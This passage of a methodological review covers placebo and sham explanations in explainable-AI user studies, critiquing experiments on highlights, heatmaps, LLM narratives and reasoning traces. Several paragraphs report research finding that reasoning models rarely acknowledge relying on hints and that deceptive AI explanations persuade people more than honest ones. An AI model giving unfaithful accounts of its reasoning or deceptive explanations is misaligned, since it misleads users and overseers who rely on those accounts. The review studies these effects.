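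The risks are greater when the decisions affect other people. Patients in a drug trial consent to the risk of receiving a placebo. If radiologists saw random heatmaps on current patients' scans, the radiologists could consent, but the patients would bear the risk of a missed tumour. Researchers should therefore use sham explanations and deliberately wrong advice only on past or invented cases, where the study's decisions cannot affect a patient, borrower or defendant. To test a system already in use, they can compare real explanations with none, if both are acceptable ways to run it.

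Even past cases carry some risk, because a doctor who has studied 40 scans with random heatmaps may go back to work with false ideas about which features the AI uses or what a tumour looks like. Researchers should debrief the doctor before he or she sees another patient, and should go through the correct reading of each scan. They should be especially reluctant to attach sham explanations to an AI system that participants use in their jobs.

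### A checklist for judging a published study

- Did the researchers include both a sham group and a no-explanation group?
- Does the paper print examples of the sham, and did anyone test what people could learn from it?
- Did the researchers verify that the real explanations were faithful? *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* reports that most don't check this thoroughly, and warns that a study of unfaithful explanations may measure only a placebo effect.
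- Apart from the explanation, did every group see the same cases, advice and facts?
- Is there any evidence that people read the explanations, especially if the paper reports no content effect?
- How many people did the researchers exclude from each group, and did the check come before or after the explanations? If it came after, look for results that include everyone.
- Does the paper test real against sham directly? Look for the confidence interval of that difference. If it includes both zero and a useful gain, the study hasn't settled the question.
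- If the paper claims that two explanations work equally well, what margin did it use, and when did the researchers choose it?
- Does the paper report how people responded to right and wrong advice separately, or only how often they followed the AI?
- Does the analysis allow for repeated decisions by the same people, and are there enough cases to generalise from?
- Do the main outcome and comparison match the preregistered plan?
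- Do the conclusions concern the outcome that the researchers measured, or do they treat ratings as evidence about decisions?

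## How sham explanations have changed decisions and understanding

Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews meets the first criterion on that checklist because it had both a sham group and a no-explanation group. Readers can therefore separate the effect of showing any explanation from the effect of its content.

### Random highlights that people followed

Lai and Tan started with 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half came from TripAdvisor, and paid online workers had invented the other half. They trained a simple AI model, which gives each word a weight, on 80% of the reviews. It classified the remaining 320 as genuine or deceptive with 87% accuracy. Each Mechanical Turk participant judged 20 of those 320 reviews, after three practice reviews with the answers. Participants earned 5 cents per review, plus 2 cents for each correct answer. Each group had 80 people, and everyone judged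 each review once, with the AI's help already on the screen.

The three groups most relevant here all saw the AI's prediction. One saw only the prediction, another also saw the ten most heavily weighted words in shades of blue, and the third also saw ten random words in the same shades. Lai and Tan report how often people followed the AI and call this "trust", but it is an agreement rate, and their exit survey did not ask about trust.

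| | Prediction only | Random highlights | Real highlights | Presence effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 64.4% | 73.4% | 78.7% | +9.0 | +5.3 |
| Agreement when the AI was right | 65.1% | 74.5% | 79.4% | +9.4 | +4.9 |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | 60.0% | 65.9% | 74.1% | +5.9 | +8.2 |
| Accuracy of the person's answers | 61.9% | 69.3% | 72.5% | +7.4 | +3.2 |

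Nearly two thirds of the rise in agreement (9.0 of 14.3 points) came from the mere presence of highlights.

In Lai and Tan's study, real highlights raised agreement with the AI by 4.9 points when it was right and by 8.2 points when it was wrong, compared with random highlights. Information that helped people judge the advice should have raised agreement more when the AI was right. This casts doubt on Lai and Tan's interpretation of the content effect as a sign that people found valuable information in the real highlights. Sensitivity (d′) was about 0.13 with the prediction only, 0.25 with random highlights and 0.17 with real ones, so all three groups were poor at telling good advice from bad. These differences are uncertain, because the AI was wrong in only about 208 of each group's 1,600 judgments, but there is no sign that the real highlights helped people spot its mistakes.

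Accuracy rose anyway because the AI was right so often. If people had followed the AI 5.3 points more often regardless of whether it was right, their accuracy would have risen by 3.9 points. The content of the real highlights raised accuracy by 3.2 points.

The random highlights increased agreement with both right and wrong advice, which looks more like goodwill than extra effort. (Effort may not help much in this task, though, because people with no assistance were right only 51% of the time.)

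Lai and Tan report p < .001 for both the presence effect and the content effect on agreement. Treating all 1,600 judgments in a group as independent would give roughly these values. If judgments by the same person correlate at 0.1, the evidence for the presence effect remains strong (p ≈ .001), but the evidence for the content effect is much weaker (p ≈ .04).

Another part of the experiment suggests why random highlights might work. Lai and Tan told some participants how accurate the AI was, sometimes giving a false figure. When participants were told it was about 50% accurate, no better than chance, agreement was 74.5%, compared with 64.4% in the prediction-only group and slightly more than with random highlights. When they were also told that this meant the AI was correct 5 out of 10 times, agreement was only 66.8%, not significantly above the prediction-only group (p = .157). People seem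 to have treated an accuracy figure as a recommendation unless they were told what it meant.

A presence effect this large could explain gains reported in studies without a sham group. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people followed correct advice more often with written explanations (74.6%) than without them (69.9%), but overrode wrong advice about as often (37.7%, compared with 40.0%). Random highlights had a larger effect in the hotel study. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a rise of under five points could easily come from the mere presence of an explanation.

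### Explanations that looked wrong

Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that a sham explanation can also lower people's opinion of the AI. Sixty students watched a system label 40 photos as cats or dogs. It was right 95% of the time for some students and 70% for others. Some saw no explanation, some saw red boxes around telling features such as eyes, ears and snouts, and some saw boxes around the background or nondescript patches of fur. The students then predicted whether the system would label each of 50 new photos correctly, and afterward estimated its accuracy as a percentage.

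Students who had seen meaningless boxes predicted significantly fewer correct labels than those who had seen meaningful boxes (p < .01) or none (p < .001). Their direct estimates were also lower, but significantly so only compared with the no-explanation group. Meaningful boxes gave the system no detectable advantage over no explanation.

The researchers invented the system and drew all the boxes by hand, so neither kind of box could show how the system worked. Both kinds were shams that differed in plausibility, so the gap between them is not a content effect. The plausible boxes had no clear presence effect, and the implausible ones had a negative presence effect.

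The study also didn't measure reliance, because the students made no decisions with the system's help and could tell cats from dogs without it. Their low forecasts may have been sensible, because a system that recognises dogs by the grass behind them could well do worse on new photos than on the 40 they had seen. The students who saw boxes had to rate how well each one explained the label, so they couldn't overlook a silly explanation as a busy user might.

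The tweet study by Papenmeier and colleagues comes closer to measuring how an implausible sham affects reliance. With the 76% accurate AI, random highlights lowered reported trust and made people accept fewer of its correct answers. They also lowered people's average rating of their own understanding of the system from 3.7 to 2.9 out of 5. When a participant and the AI had made the same mistake, the participant went on to correct it in 19% of cases with random highlights and 5% with no highlights. That comparison rests on very few cases, since the AI was wrong about only three or four tweets per person. Together, the results suggest that random highlights made people rely less on the AI, sometimes to their benefit.

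Those random highlights lowered trust even though they gave readers some of the real explanation. They marked four words in tweets that averaged 14 or 15 words. When Papenmeier and colleagues fed the AI only those four words, it reproduced its original answer about three quarters of the time, whereas guessing would match it half the time.

In *Explanations considered harmful* (2024), Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues asked 22 master's students in AI to solve 19 logic puzzles with advice from an imitation of ChatGPT. The advice was right for 13 puzzles, but six of those came with misleading explanations, which gave an irrelevant reason for the right answer. In one puzzle, the student had to find the word that didn't belong. The AI correctly chose "flowers", because the other words were names of flowers, but its explanation said the other words were colours.

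When the advice was right, students did much worse on the puzzles with misleading explanations than on those with good ones (p < .001). A randomly chosen score from the puzzles with good explanations would be higher than one from the puzzles with misleading explanations about 79% of the time. Students' confidence in their answers did not differ significantly (p = .086). To get these puzzles wrong, students had to reject correct advice, so the misleading explanations probably raised doubts or led them to look for a different answer. Cabitza and colleagues instead suggest that students were satisfied with the misleading explanations and so didn't check the advice, but satisfied students would have accepted the AI's answer and been right.

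The good and misleading explanations came with different puzzles, so differences between the puzzles may have affected the results. Cabitza and colleagues report that the puzzles with misleading explanations were easier. If so, the true harm would be larger than the measured harm. A safer design would give every puzzle a good explanation for half of the students and a misleading one for the other half. No group got the advice without an explanation, so the study also can't show whether misleading explanations were worse than none.

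### Flawed heatmaps that made no measurable difference

If implausible explanations reliably put people off, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, should have seen it. They asked 1,058 people on Mechanical Turk to guess people's ages from photos of their faces. Most groups saw an AI's guess first, and some of these also saw a heatmap. The advice always came from the same AI, so only the heatmap varied:

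- Real heatmaps mostly highlighted the eyes, lines on the face, and the nose and mouth.
- "Spurious" heatmaps came from a different AI, which the researchers had trained on photos whose background brightness gave away the person's age. They often highlighted the background as well as the face.
- Random heatmaps highlighted a patch near the edge of the photo, whatever the photo showed.

| | Average error in years | 95% interval |
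|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10.0 | 9.4 to 10.5 |
| AI's guess only | 8.4 | 7.8 to 9.0 |
| AI's guess and random heatmap | 8.7 | 8.1 to 9.2 |
| AI's guess and spurious heatmap | 8.5 | 8.0 to 9.1 |
| AI's guess and real heatmap | 8.0 | 7.5 to 8.5 |

The presence effect was a 0.3-year increase in error, and the content effect was a 0.7-year decrease. Neither was statistically significant. Chu and colleagues also measured how close people's guesses were to the AI's, which they call trust, and found no significant differences between the explanation groups and the group that saw only the AI's guess.

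Chu and colleagues' data can't support their firm conclusion that the quality of the explanations was unimportant. The confidence intervals are compatible with real heatmaps having moved guesses up to 1.08 years closer to the AI's, and with random ones having moved them up to 1.48 years further away. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that such effects would be sizeable, at 30 to 40% of the usual distance. They had planned the study to detect differences of one year in error. By the same planning figures, which treat one person's guesses as independent, they had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting a content effect of 0.7 years.

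Participants' ratings show that the flaws were less obvious to them than to the researchers. They rated how understandable and reasonable the explanations were, giving the real heatmaps 5.37 out of 7, the spurious ones 5.05 and the random ones 4.71. Some noticed that the random heatmaps missed the face. One wrote that the AI had done a poor job of recognising faces, "but the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

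Another group saw no heatmap, but the researchers introduced the AI as a teammate called Pat and showed a picture of a robot next to each guess. This group's average error was 8.0 years, the same as that of the group with real heatmaps. Neither group differed significantly from the one that saw only the AI's guess, so this is weak evidence that Pat helped. However, it shows that a decoration with no information about the guess can match a real explanation in a study of this size.

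### How wrong an explanation can be before people stop learning

The experiments so far mostly measured whether people followed an AI or thought well of it, whereas Baer and colleagues measured whether people learned how it worked. Their 200 participants saw line charts with accurate or misplaced highlights and predicted whether a simulated AI would label each chart A or B. The label depended on one peak or valley among many of similar size. An accurate highlight showed people where to look but not which label to choose, so they still had to work out the rule. They practised on 20 charts, learning the AI's answer after each one, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback.

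Each participant saw highlights that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. On the final 20 charts, the groups averaged 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% accuracy respectively, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

For each comparison, Baer and colleagues tested for a significant drop in accuracy and ran a non-inferiority test with a margin of two extra errors in 20 predictions, or 10 percentage points. If neither test succeeds, the comparison is inconclusive.

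| Correctness of highlights | Change in accuracy | 95% interval | Significant drop? | Drop of 10 points ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | −6.6 points | −14.8 to 1.7 | No (p = .059) | No (p = .206) |
| 85% to 70% | −8.1 points | −14.2 to −1.9 | Yes (p = .006) | No (p = .267) |
| 70% to 55% | −1.9 points | −7.0 to 3.2 | No (p = .232) | Yes (p = .001) |
| 100% to 70% | −14.6 points | −22.2 to −7.0 | Yes (p < .001) | No (p = .886) |
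| 100% to 55% | −16.5 points | −24.0 to −9.0 | Yes (p < .001) | No (p = .956) |

Only the result in the first row is inconclusive. Highlights that are 85% correct might be as good as perfect ones, or they might lead people to make nearly three more errors in 20.

Baer and colleagues think the results suggest a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors do no more harm. A steady decline would fit the results about as well. The drops in accuracy from the 100% group to the 85% group and from the 85% group to the 70% group were similar in size. Only one was significant, but that is little evidence that they differ. Accuracy was flat between the 70% and 55% groups, but the 70% group was already within 5 points of guessing, so accuracy could not have fallen another 10 points unless people did worse than chance.

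Average scores also don't show how many people worked out the rule, and fewer did when the highlights were less correct. When the highlights were fully correct, 23 of 51 people got at least 80% of the final predictions right, but nobody scored above 75% when the highlights were 70% or 55% correct.

Some people predicted the AI well without being able to state its rule. Of the 23 high scorers, 12 described the right pattern when asked what the AI used, 9 described a wrong one, and 2 named none. The other 11 may have learned something they couldn't put into words. A researcher who tests understanding only by asking people to explain the AI would miss about half of those who could predict it.

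The most important result for placebo tests is that people barely outperformed guessing when they saw a highlight that was 70% correct, which is far from a sham. If the "real" explanations in a study are this unfaithful, the researcher may find no content effect and blame explanations in general. The harm from partial errors may depend on the format, though. A highlight that partly misses the right region of a chart can make a different peak look like the important one, while a list of ten words with three wrong ones still includes seven useful words.

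Baer and colleagues had no group without highlights, so they can't tell whether the worst highlights merely failed to help or drew people away from the right region. They describe an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which wrong explanations seemed to do lasting harm. People who had used them to classify architectural styles were worse at the task when they later worked alone.

The participants also rated the explanations on five statements. Among those who saw fully correct highlights, people who gave higher ratings tended to predict better, with correlations from .28 to .43. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero. If ratings are informative only when explanations are perfect, researchers can't rely on satisfaction scales to detect poor explanations, even though that is when they most need a warning.

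Much of this pattern could be due to how little accuracy varied in the two worst groups. Guessing alone on 20 charts would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the actual figures were 13.1 and 12.5, so there was hardly any real difference in skill that the ratings could have correlated with. This explains the group with 85% correct highlights less well, because its scores varied more (17.9 points) and most of its correlations were still near zero. But with about 50 people per group, a correlation of .35 in one group and zero in another could differ by chance, and Baer and colleagues rightly call this analysis exploratory.

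When the highlights were 55% correct, 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although as a group they predicted its answers no better than chance. When the highlights were fully correct, 59% agreed.

### Does it matter whether users can check the explanation?

The studies of reliance have mixed results, possibly because sham explanations raise reliance when users can't check them and give them the benefit of the doubt, but lower it when they look wrong. The table shows how this fits the experiments that compared a sham with no explanation.

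| Study | Did the sham look wrong? | Result compared with no explanation | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and Tan | Hard for users to tell | Agreement rose by 9 points | Yes |
| Nourani and colleagues | Yes | Perceived accuracy fell | Yes, but this isn't reliance |
| Papenmeier and colleagues, 76% accurate AI | Probably | Reported trust and acceptance of right answers fell | Yes |
| Papenmeier and colleagues, 97% accurate AI | Probably | People accepted fewer right answers but followed its one mistake more | Partly |
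| Chu and colleagues | To some users | No significant change | Unclear |

The hotel study gives the strongest support for the first half of the account. People couldn't tell genuine reviews from fake ones, so they had little basis for deciding which words should matter. Training didn't fully solve this in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), a later study of the same task. Participants found tutorials on the AI's clues useful, but couldn't understand why some words pointed to a fake review. The false accuracy figure also supports the account. Agreement rose when people saw "50%" but hardly rose when they also read what it meant, and only the clarity of the number differed, not the task. This evidence is indirect because an accuracy figure isn't an explanation.

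Offensive tweets and pet photos are much easier to judge, so a reader who sees "the" highlighted in a tweet, or a box around grass in a photo, has good reason to doubt the AI. The misleading explanations in the logic puzzles could have lowered reliance in the same way, but that study compared them only with good explanations, and the students' confidence barely changed.

The Eurovision study doesn't fit the account well. Users could hardly check whether a line of lyrics decides a song contest, yet the bogus explanations did not make them switch more, and they seldom switched at all. On the mathematics website by Ooge and colleagues, placebo explanations led students to accept more recommendations, even though many students noticed that the explanations were empty. The account should distinguish empty explanations from wrong ones, because an empty explanation can't look wrong in the way a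 misplaced highlight can.

Other studies can't test the account because they measured learning (Baer and colleagues and the chess and pension studies) or had participants choose between two models (the Airbnb study).

A more basic weakness is that nobody measured in advance whether users could check the explanations. Without such a measure, one can read any rise in reliance as a sign that users couldn't check the sham, and any fall as a sign that it looked wrong. In the age study, the researchers thought the random heatmaps were obviously wrong. If so, the account predicts a fall in reliance, and the study seems to contradict it. But participants rated these heatmaps above the midpoint of the scale, so perhaps most of them saw nothing wrong, in which case the account predicts no fall. Nourani and colleagues came closest to measuring this in advance. They had 14 people rate the boxes before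 the experiment, then revised or dropped the boxes that too many raters failed to judge as intended.

Users' ability to judge the advice itself could matter more than whether they can check the explanation. People who can't tell a fake review from a genuine one have no firm answer of their own, so almost anything could push them towards the AI. On this view, a sham affects reliance much more when people are unsure of the answer. This explains the rise in the hotel study on its own, but not why meaningless boxes lowered the forecasts of students who had seen exactly how often the system was right.

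People may also fail to check explanations even when they could. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they decided whether to accept an AI's advice about a shift plan. When the advice came with an explanation, they looked significantly more at the explanation and less at the plan, which they needed to check the advice. They accepted about as many suggestions as they did without explanations. The paper takes this as a sign that explanations reassured people instead of giving them evidence to evaluate. If this is common, an explanation that an expert could easily refute may still have the same effect as one that nobody can check.

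A direct test would keep the AI and the task the same and vary only how the sham looks. Film reviews would suit it better than hotel reviews, because some are plainly positive or negative and others are hard to classify. One group would see no highlights, a second would see random highlights on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and a third would see random highlights only on words such as "the" and "of". Pilot raters would first confirm that the third group's highlights look wrong and the second group's don't. If the effect depends on how plausible the highlights look, the second group should follow the AI more than the first, and the third group less. If it depends instead on how sure people are of their own answers, both kinds of highlights should have their largest effects on reviews that are hard to classify. The researcher should look mainly at cases where the AI is wrong, because highlighted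 adjectives may help people classify the review themselves, which would raise agreement with correct advice for a different reason.

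## Testing written explanations from language models

A program can highlight random words regardless of their meaning, but it is much harder to write a fluent explanation that gives the reader no information. Suppose an AI advises against a loan and a language model explains the advice: "The income of $31,000 is low for this amount, and the applicant missed two payments last year." Both facts may be true and relevant even if the AI based its advice on the applicant's postcode. An officer who reads them could make a better decision while misunderstanding how the AI works. If the AI had advised approval, the same language model would probably have cited the applicant's steady job.

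Chatbots routinely give supporting details with their answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) calls these details "explanations". They are reasons to think an answer is correct, and they need not reflect how the model arrived at it.

### Three questions that need separate tests

| Question | What to compare | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
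| Is the text faithful? | The AI's output before and after a change to the stated reason | Whether the output changes as the text implies |
| Does the content help people decide? | Real text; sham text | Accuracy, and how well people tell right advice from wrong |
| Does the presence of text persuade people? | Sham text; no text | How often people follow right and wrong advice |

The first test needs no human participants. In the loan example, the researcher could raise the income to $60,000 and see whether the AI still advises against the loan. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats utility (whether an explanation helps users reach their goal) as separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

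Many language models now write a series of steps, called a reasoning trace, before the answer. These traces need a faithfulness test too, even though they look like records of how the model reached its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites research in which models trained to reason acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) intervened inside small models during a simple lookup task and found that about three quarters of the stated steps affected the result. The more common test, which edits the text of the trace and checks whether the answer changes, gave higher scores in every condition, so researchers who use it should treat the result as an upper limit.

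People can't check whether a model's reasoning trace is faithful by reading it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 people traces for simple maths problems and asked which of four earlier sentences would, if deleted, change a later one. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one problem about a man who runs sprints, the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" rather than the sentence with the distances. The test measures how one sentence affects a later one, not what determined the answer. Deleting the distances may have changed nothing because the model could still read them in the question.

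### Five experiments on energy forecasts

*Quality Without Usefulness*, by Lukassen and colleagues, covers the second and third questions, but its participants were language models. The researchers trained a model to forecast a French household's weekly electricity use from its use in the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. They used SHAP, the method from the Airbnb study, to score the inputs for each of 60 weeks. The language models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 then turned the numbers into short narratives for lay readers.

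The same two models also acted as judges, making 2,730 judgments across five experiments. Their instructions described them as having only a limited background in statistics.

| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in the placebo test | 45.0% | 47.9% (shuffled: 45.8%) |
| Predict how the forecast would change if some inputs changed | 53.3% | 57.9% |
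| Estimate the error for a new week after studying five examples, with or without narratives | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise forecasts made from corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the last difference was significant. The others are weak evidence that narratives are useless, partly because the error task was hard. The judges had to choose one of four size ranges, and a judge who always chose "5 to 15%" would have been right for 29 of the 60 weeks, or 48%. No group in the first two experiments did that well. If judges can tell so little about the error from the numbers on the screen, even an excellent narrative of those numbers can't add much.

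For the last task, the researchers replaced the household's recent electricity use with abnormally low figures in winter and abnormally high ones in summer. The judges then labeled each forecast reliable or unreliable. With narratives, they caught half as many corrupted forecasts as without them, but accepted slightly more of the good ones (98.3%, compared with 95.0%). Sensitivity (d′) was about 1.1 either way. The narratives therefore made the judges more willing to call any forecast reliable, without making them noticeably worse at telling good forecasts from bad. This greater willingness is still dangerous if the main purpose of the check is to catch bad data. The experiment had no shuffled narratives, so it can't show whether the false reassurance came from the narratives' content or from their presence.

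### Did the presence of text raise confidence?

In the placebo test, shuffled narratives raised confidence about two thirds as much as real ones did, though both increases were small. The paper concludes that the presence of text, rather than its content, causes the increase.

The evidence for this is weak. The effect of shuffled narratives fell just short of significance (p = .051), and the non-significant difference between real and shuffled narratives (p = .12) doesn't show that their effects were equal. The researchers ran an equivalence analysis only for accuracy, and it was inconclusive. The estimated probability that real and shuffled narratives differed by a negligible amount was 43.1%, below the researchers' own standard of 95%. Even the total effect on confidence is uncertain, because the first experiment also compared real narratives with none and found no significant difference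 (3.92 and 3.81, p = .62).

The two judges also behaved differently.

| Average confidence (1 to 5) | No narrative | Shuffled | Real | Presence effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.62 | 3.71 | 3.90 | +0.09 | +0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 4.00 | 4.09 | 4.00 | +0.09 | −0.09 |

For DeepSeek-R1, content mattered about twice as much as presence. The pooled content effect looks small because GPT-4o's was negative.

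The averages hide another difference, in how often the judges were highly confident. They gave a confidence of 4 or 5 in 81% of cases with no narrative, 84% with a shuffled one and 94% with the real one. By this measure, having any narrative adds 3 points, and having the real one instead of a shuffled one adds another 10. The shuffled average is close to the real one partly because 15 of the 240 shuffled judgments had a confidence of 5, compared with 2 of the 240 real ones. Only 2 of those 15 were correct. Nobody planned this comparison in advance, so it doesn't establish that content affects confidence, but the conclusion drawn from the averages isn't firm, because it reverses under this measure.

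The shuffled narratives also contained statements about how much confidence readers could place in the forecast, because the researchers had asked the language models to include them. The example they print describes the forecasting model's reliability as "reasonably solid" and ends by assuring the reader that the forecast is trustworthy to within about 25 kWh, but the forecast was wrong by 33 kWh. Sentences like these fit almost any week, so they still make sense when each narrative is paired with a different forecast. If they raised the judges' confidence, the design counts this as an effect of an explanation's presence, even though it came from content that the real and shuffled texts shared.

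A better design would leave such assurances out of both the sham and the real text. Alternatively, the no-narrative group could see the same assurance as a separate line. The researcher could then add a second sham, a made-up narrative about the right week, to avoid the mismatched details of a shuffled narrative.

### Language models as stand-ins for participants

Simulated participants are inexpensive to use and helpful for preparing a study. A language model can quickly check a hundred versions of a sham explanation for leaks, and flag contradictions or instructions that are easy to misread.

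Language-model judges are much less useful for measuring a presence effect, because that effect depends on how people divide their attention. A language model processes the whole text every time, while people may get bored after ten cases, skim the text when the advice matches their first answer, or give a polite rating to a system that seems to be trying. *Quality Without Usefulness* suggests that fluent text may sway people even more than it swayed its judges. That is possible, but people who skip the text would be swayed less.

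The paper cites some evidence on how well language models substitute for people. In a 2024 study by Bona and colleagues, the models reproduced human conclusions about the broad qualities of explanations but were weaker at checking numbers, and the energy tasks depended heavily on numbers. A model that matched people's ratings also might not match their behaviour, since people's ratings and decisions often differ.

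The 600 judgments in the placebo test can also give a false sense of precision, because they came from only two language models. The researchers had set both to answer as consistently as possible, so repeating the questions would add almost no information. Two models are also too few to represent language models in general, let alone people, and both have newer successors that might handle the tasks differently. In the first experiment, about 13% of the responses had no usable confidence rating, and most of these also had no valid answer and were counted as wrong.

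A researcher could check whether simulated participants reproduce the result of an old placebo test before relying on them for a new one. Lai and Tan's hotel-review study would be a good choice because random highlights raised agreement among people by 9 points. Models whose training data may include the published results would need to be tested on new reviews. Even if the simulated participants reproduced the result, they might not match people on other tasks.

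### What human readers do with written explanations

Kim and colleagues asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them answers from a fictional chatbot. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

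This study had no sham explanations. Neither did *LLM4Trust* (2026), in which 20 volunteers were more accurate and more confident when they had a language model's explanations. But Kim and colleagues also found a sign that people read the text. When an explanation contradicted itself, people relied on wrong answers less than when they had no explanation. The contradictions arose naturally in the chatbots' output, so they appeared only with certain questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

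Other researchers have compared fluent explanations that differ in content. Danry and colleagues, in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), collected 23,840 judgments from 1,192 people. Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than both deceptive labels with no explanation and honest explanations. The mere presence of an explanation can't account for the second result, because both groups had one. That result also shows that explanations with more persuasive content aren't necessarily better for users.

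A written explanation can mislead people even when its statements are true. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students each check 80 chest X-rays with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Radiologists rated how factually correct each explanation was, separately from whether the advice was right. Participants relied too much on the AI when it gave written explanations, but less so when a heatmap accompanied the text. When the AI was wrong, explanations with more correct facts made people more likely to agree with it. For example, a text might accurately describe a shadow on the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. A placebo test with written explanations should therefore record whether each text is true of the case, as well as whether the advice is right.

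People also care about reasons when no answer is objectively right. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people three AI advisers on everyday moral dilemmas. One recommended the option that fitted the person's values but gave reasons that didn't, one recommended the opposite option for reasons that did, and one matched on both. People most often wanted to consult the adviser with fitting reasons and the opposite recommendation (40% of choices). All three gave reasons, so the preference must come from the content of the advice. The study measured which adviser people chose, not whether they followed the advice. People often refused to let even advisers with fitting reasons act on their behalf, rejecting all three in 38% of those choices, compared with 12% when choosing whom to consult.

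Two studies come close to including a sham explanation. In the first, *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024), 99 people judged headlines that language models had suggested for news articles. Some suggestions came only with a claim to have thought carefully, which is nearly a placebic explanation. Others came with a deliberately false justification. When people rated the suggestions one at a time, trust did not differ significantly between any of the explanation styles (p = .60). When they ranked them side by side, they put ordinary justifications above false ones, and both above the claim of careful thought, which some said made the assistant less trustworthy. Seeing the styles together seems to have helped people recognize the shams. But the researchers measured only reported trust and did not check that the ordinary justifications were faithful.

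The other near-sham control is the "no explanation" condition in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Everyone could open the two documents on which the verdict was based. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. The "no explanation" group instead saw a sentence such as "The AI system has judged this claim to be False, with 31% certainty," which only repeated what was already on the screen. Despite its label, this is a placebic explanation, so the study measures the effects of an explanation's content but has no true no-explanation group.

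| | Restated verdict | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Rated usefulness of the explanation (1 to 7) | 4.70 | 5.12 | 4.98 |

Reliance did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .164), and d′ was about 1 in all three. People with real explanations opened fewer documents, so the content did change how they worked. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence made up for the missing explanations. If so, the study may have found little effect of content because the placebic group got the same information from the evidence. The placebic sentence scored well above the middle of the usefulness scale.

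### Reasoning traces

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested the effect of showing people an AI's reasoning. Their 752 participants judged job candidates, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. One group saw only the message "AI is thinking" before the recommendation. Another saw one line of reasoning, and a third saw three lines that reached the same conclusion.

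In the second half of the study, participants also saw a rating of each candidate's personality, which they knew the AI didn't have. Agreement with the AI was then 77.3% without reasoning, 81.3% with the short version and 81.7% with the long one. The small difference between the two versions hints that the presence of reasoning mattered more than its amount. But both versions gave real reasoning about the candidate, and one good argument may be enough to convince someone. A group that saw reasoning about other candidates could have tested directly whether the content mattered.

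In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed five groups of about 25 high-school graduates answers to difficult science and maths problems. Half of the answers were wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
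| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, which doesn't support the paper's conclusion that traces made people accept answers regardless of whether they were right. The gain is only about two standard errors, so it may be partly luck, but it looks more like traces helped people recognize right answers than persuaded them to accept any answer.

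The arguments were bogus explanations, because the language model that wrote them hadn't produced the answers. People accepted about as many right answers with the arguments as with the real traces. They also found the arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the traces. But the arguments contained physics, chemistry and maths that could help people judge the answer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of simply having an explanation.

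A search of preprints up to December 2026 found no study that showed people shuffled or random reasoning traces, though one may exist elsewhere. *Watching AI Think* (2026) has a design that would suit such a study. It displayed different kinds of "thinking" for five seconds, or none, before a chatbot's suggestion, and generated the suggestions the same way for every group. A researcher could test whether people respond to signs of effort by using this design with a generic trace about reading the question, comparing the options and checking the result.

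A trace from another case works as a control for job candidates if a program fills in the current candidate's ratings, but it works poorly for maths problems, where people would easily notice the mismatch. Shuffling the steps of the real trace keeps every fact, so it tests whether people follow the argument rather than whether they need the information. A trace that another model writes to fit the displayed answer is more convincing, but it has the same weakness as the arguments in Palod and colleagues' study.

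The sham also has to be about as hard to read as the real trace. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated raw traces 3.46 out of 5 for how easy each step was to follow, and rated traces that a program had generated to be correct 4.84. A neat sham could therefore do better than a messy real trace just because it is easier to read. The sham has to match the real trace in tone as well. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) varied the errors in a trace separately from how confident it sounded, and a placebo test could likewise use confident and hesitant versions of both the real and the sham trace.
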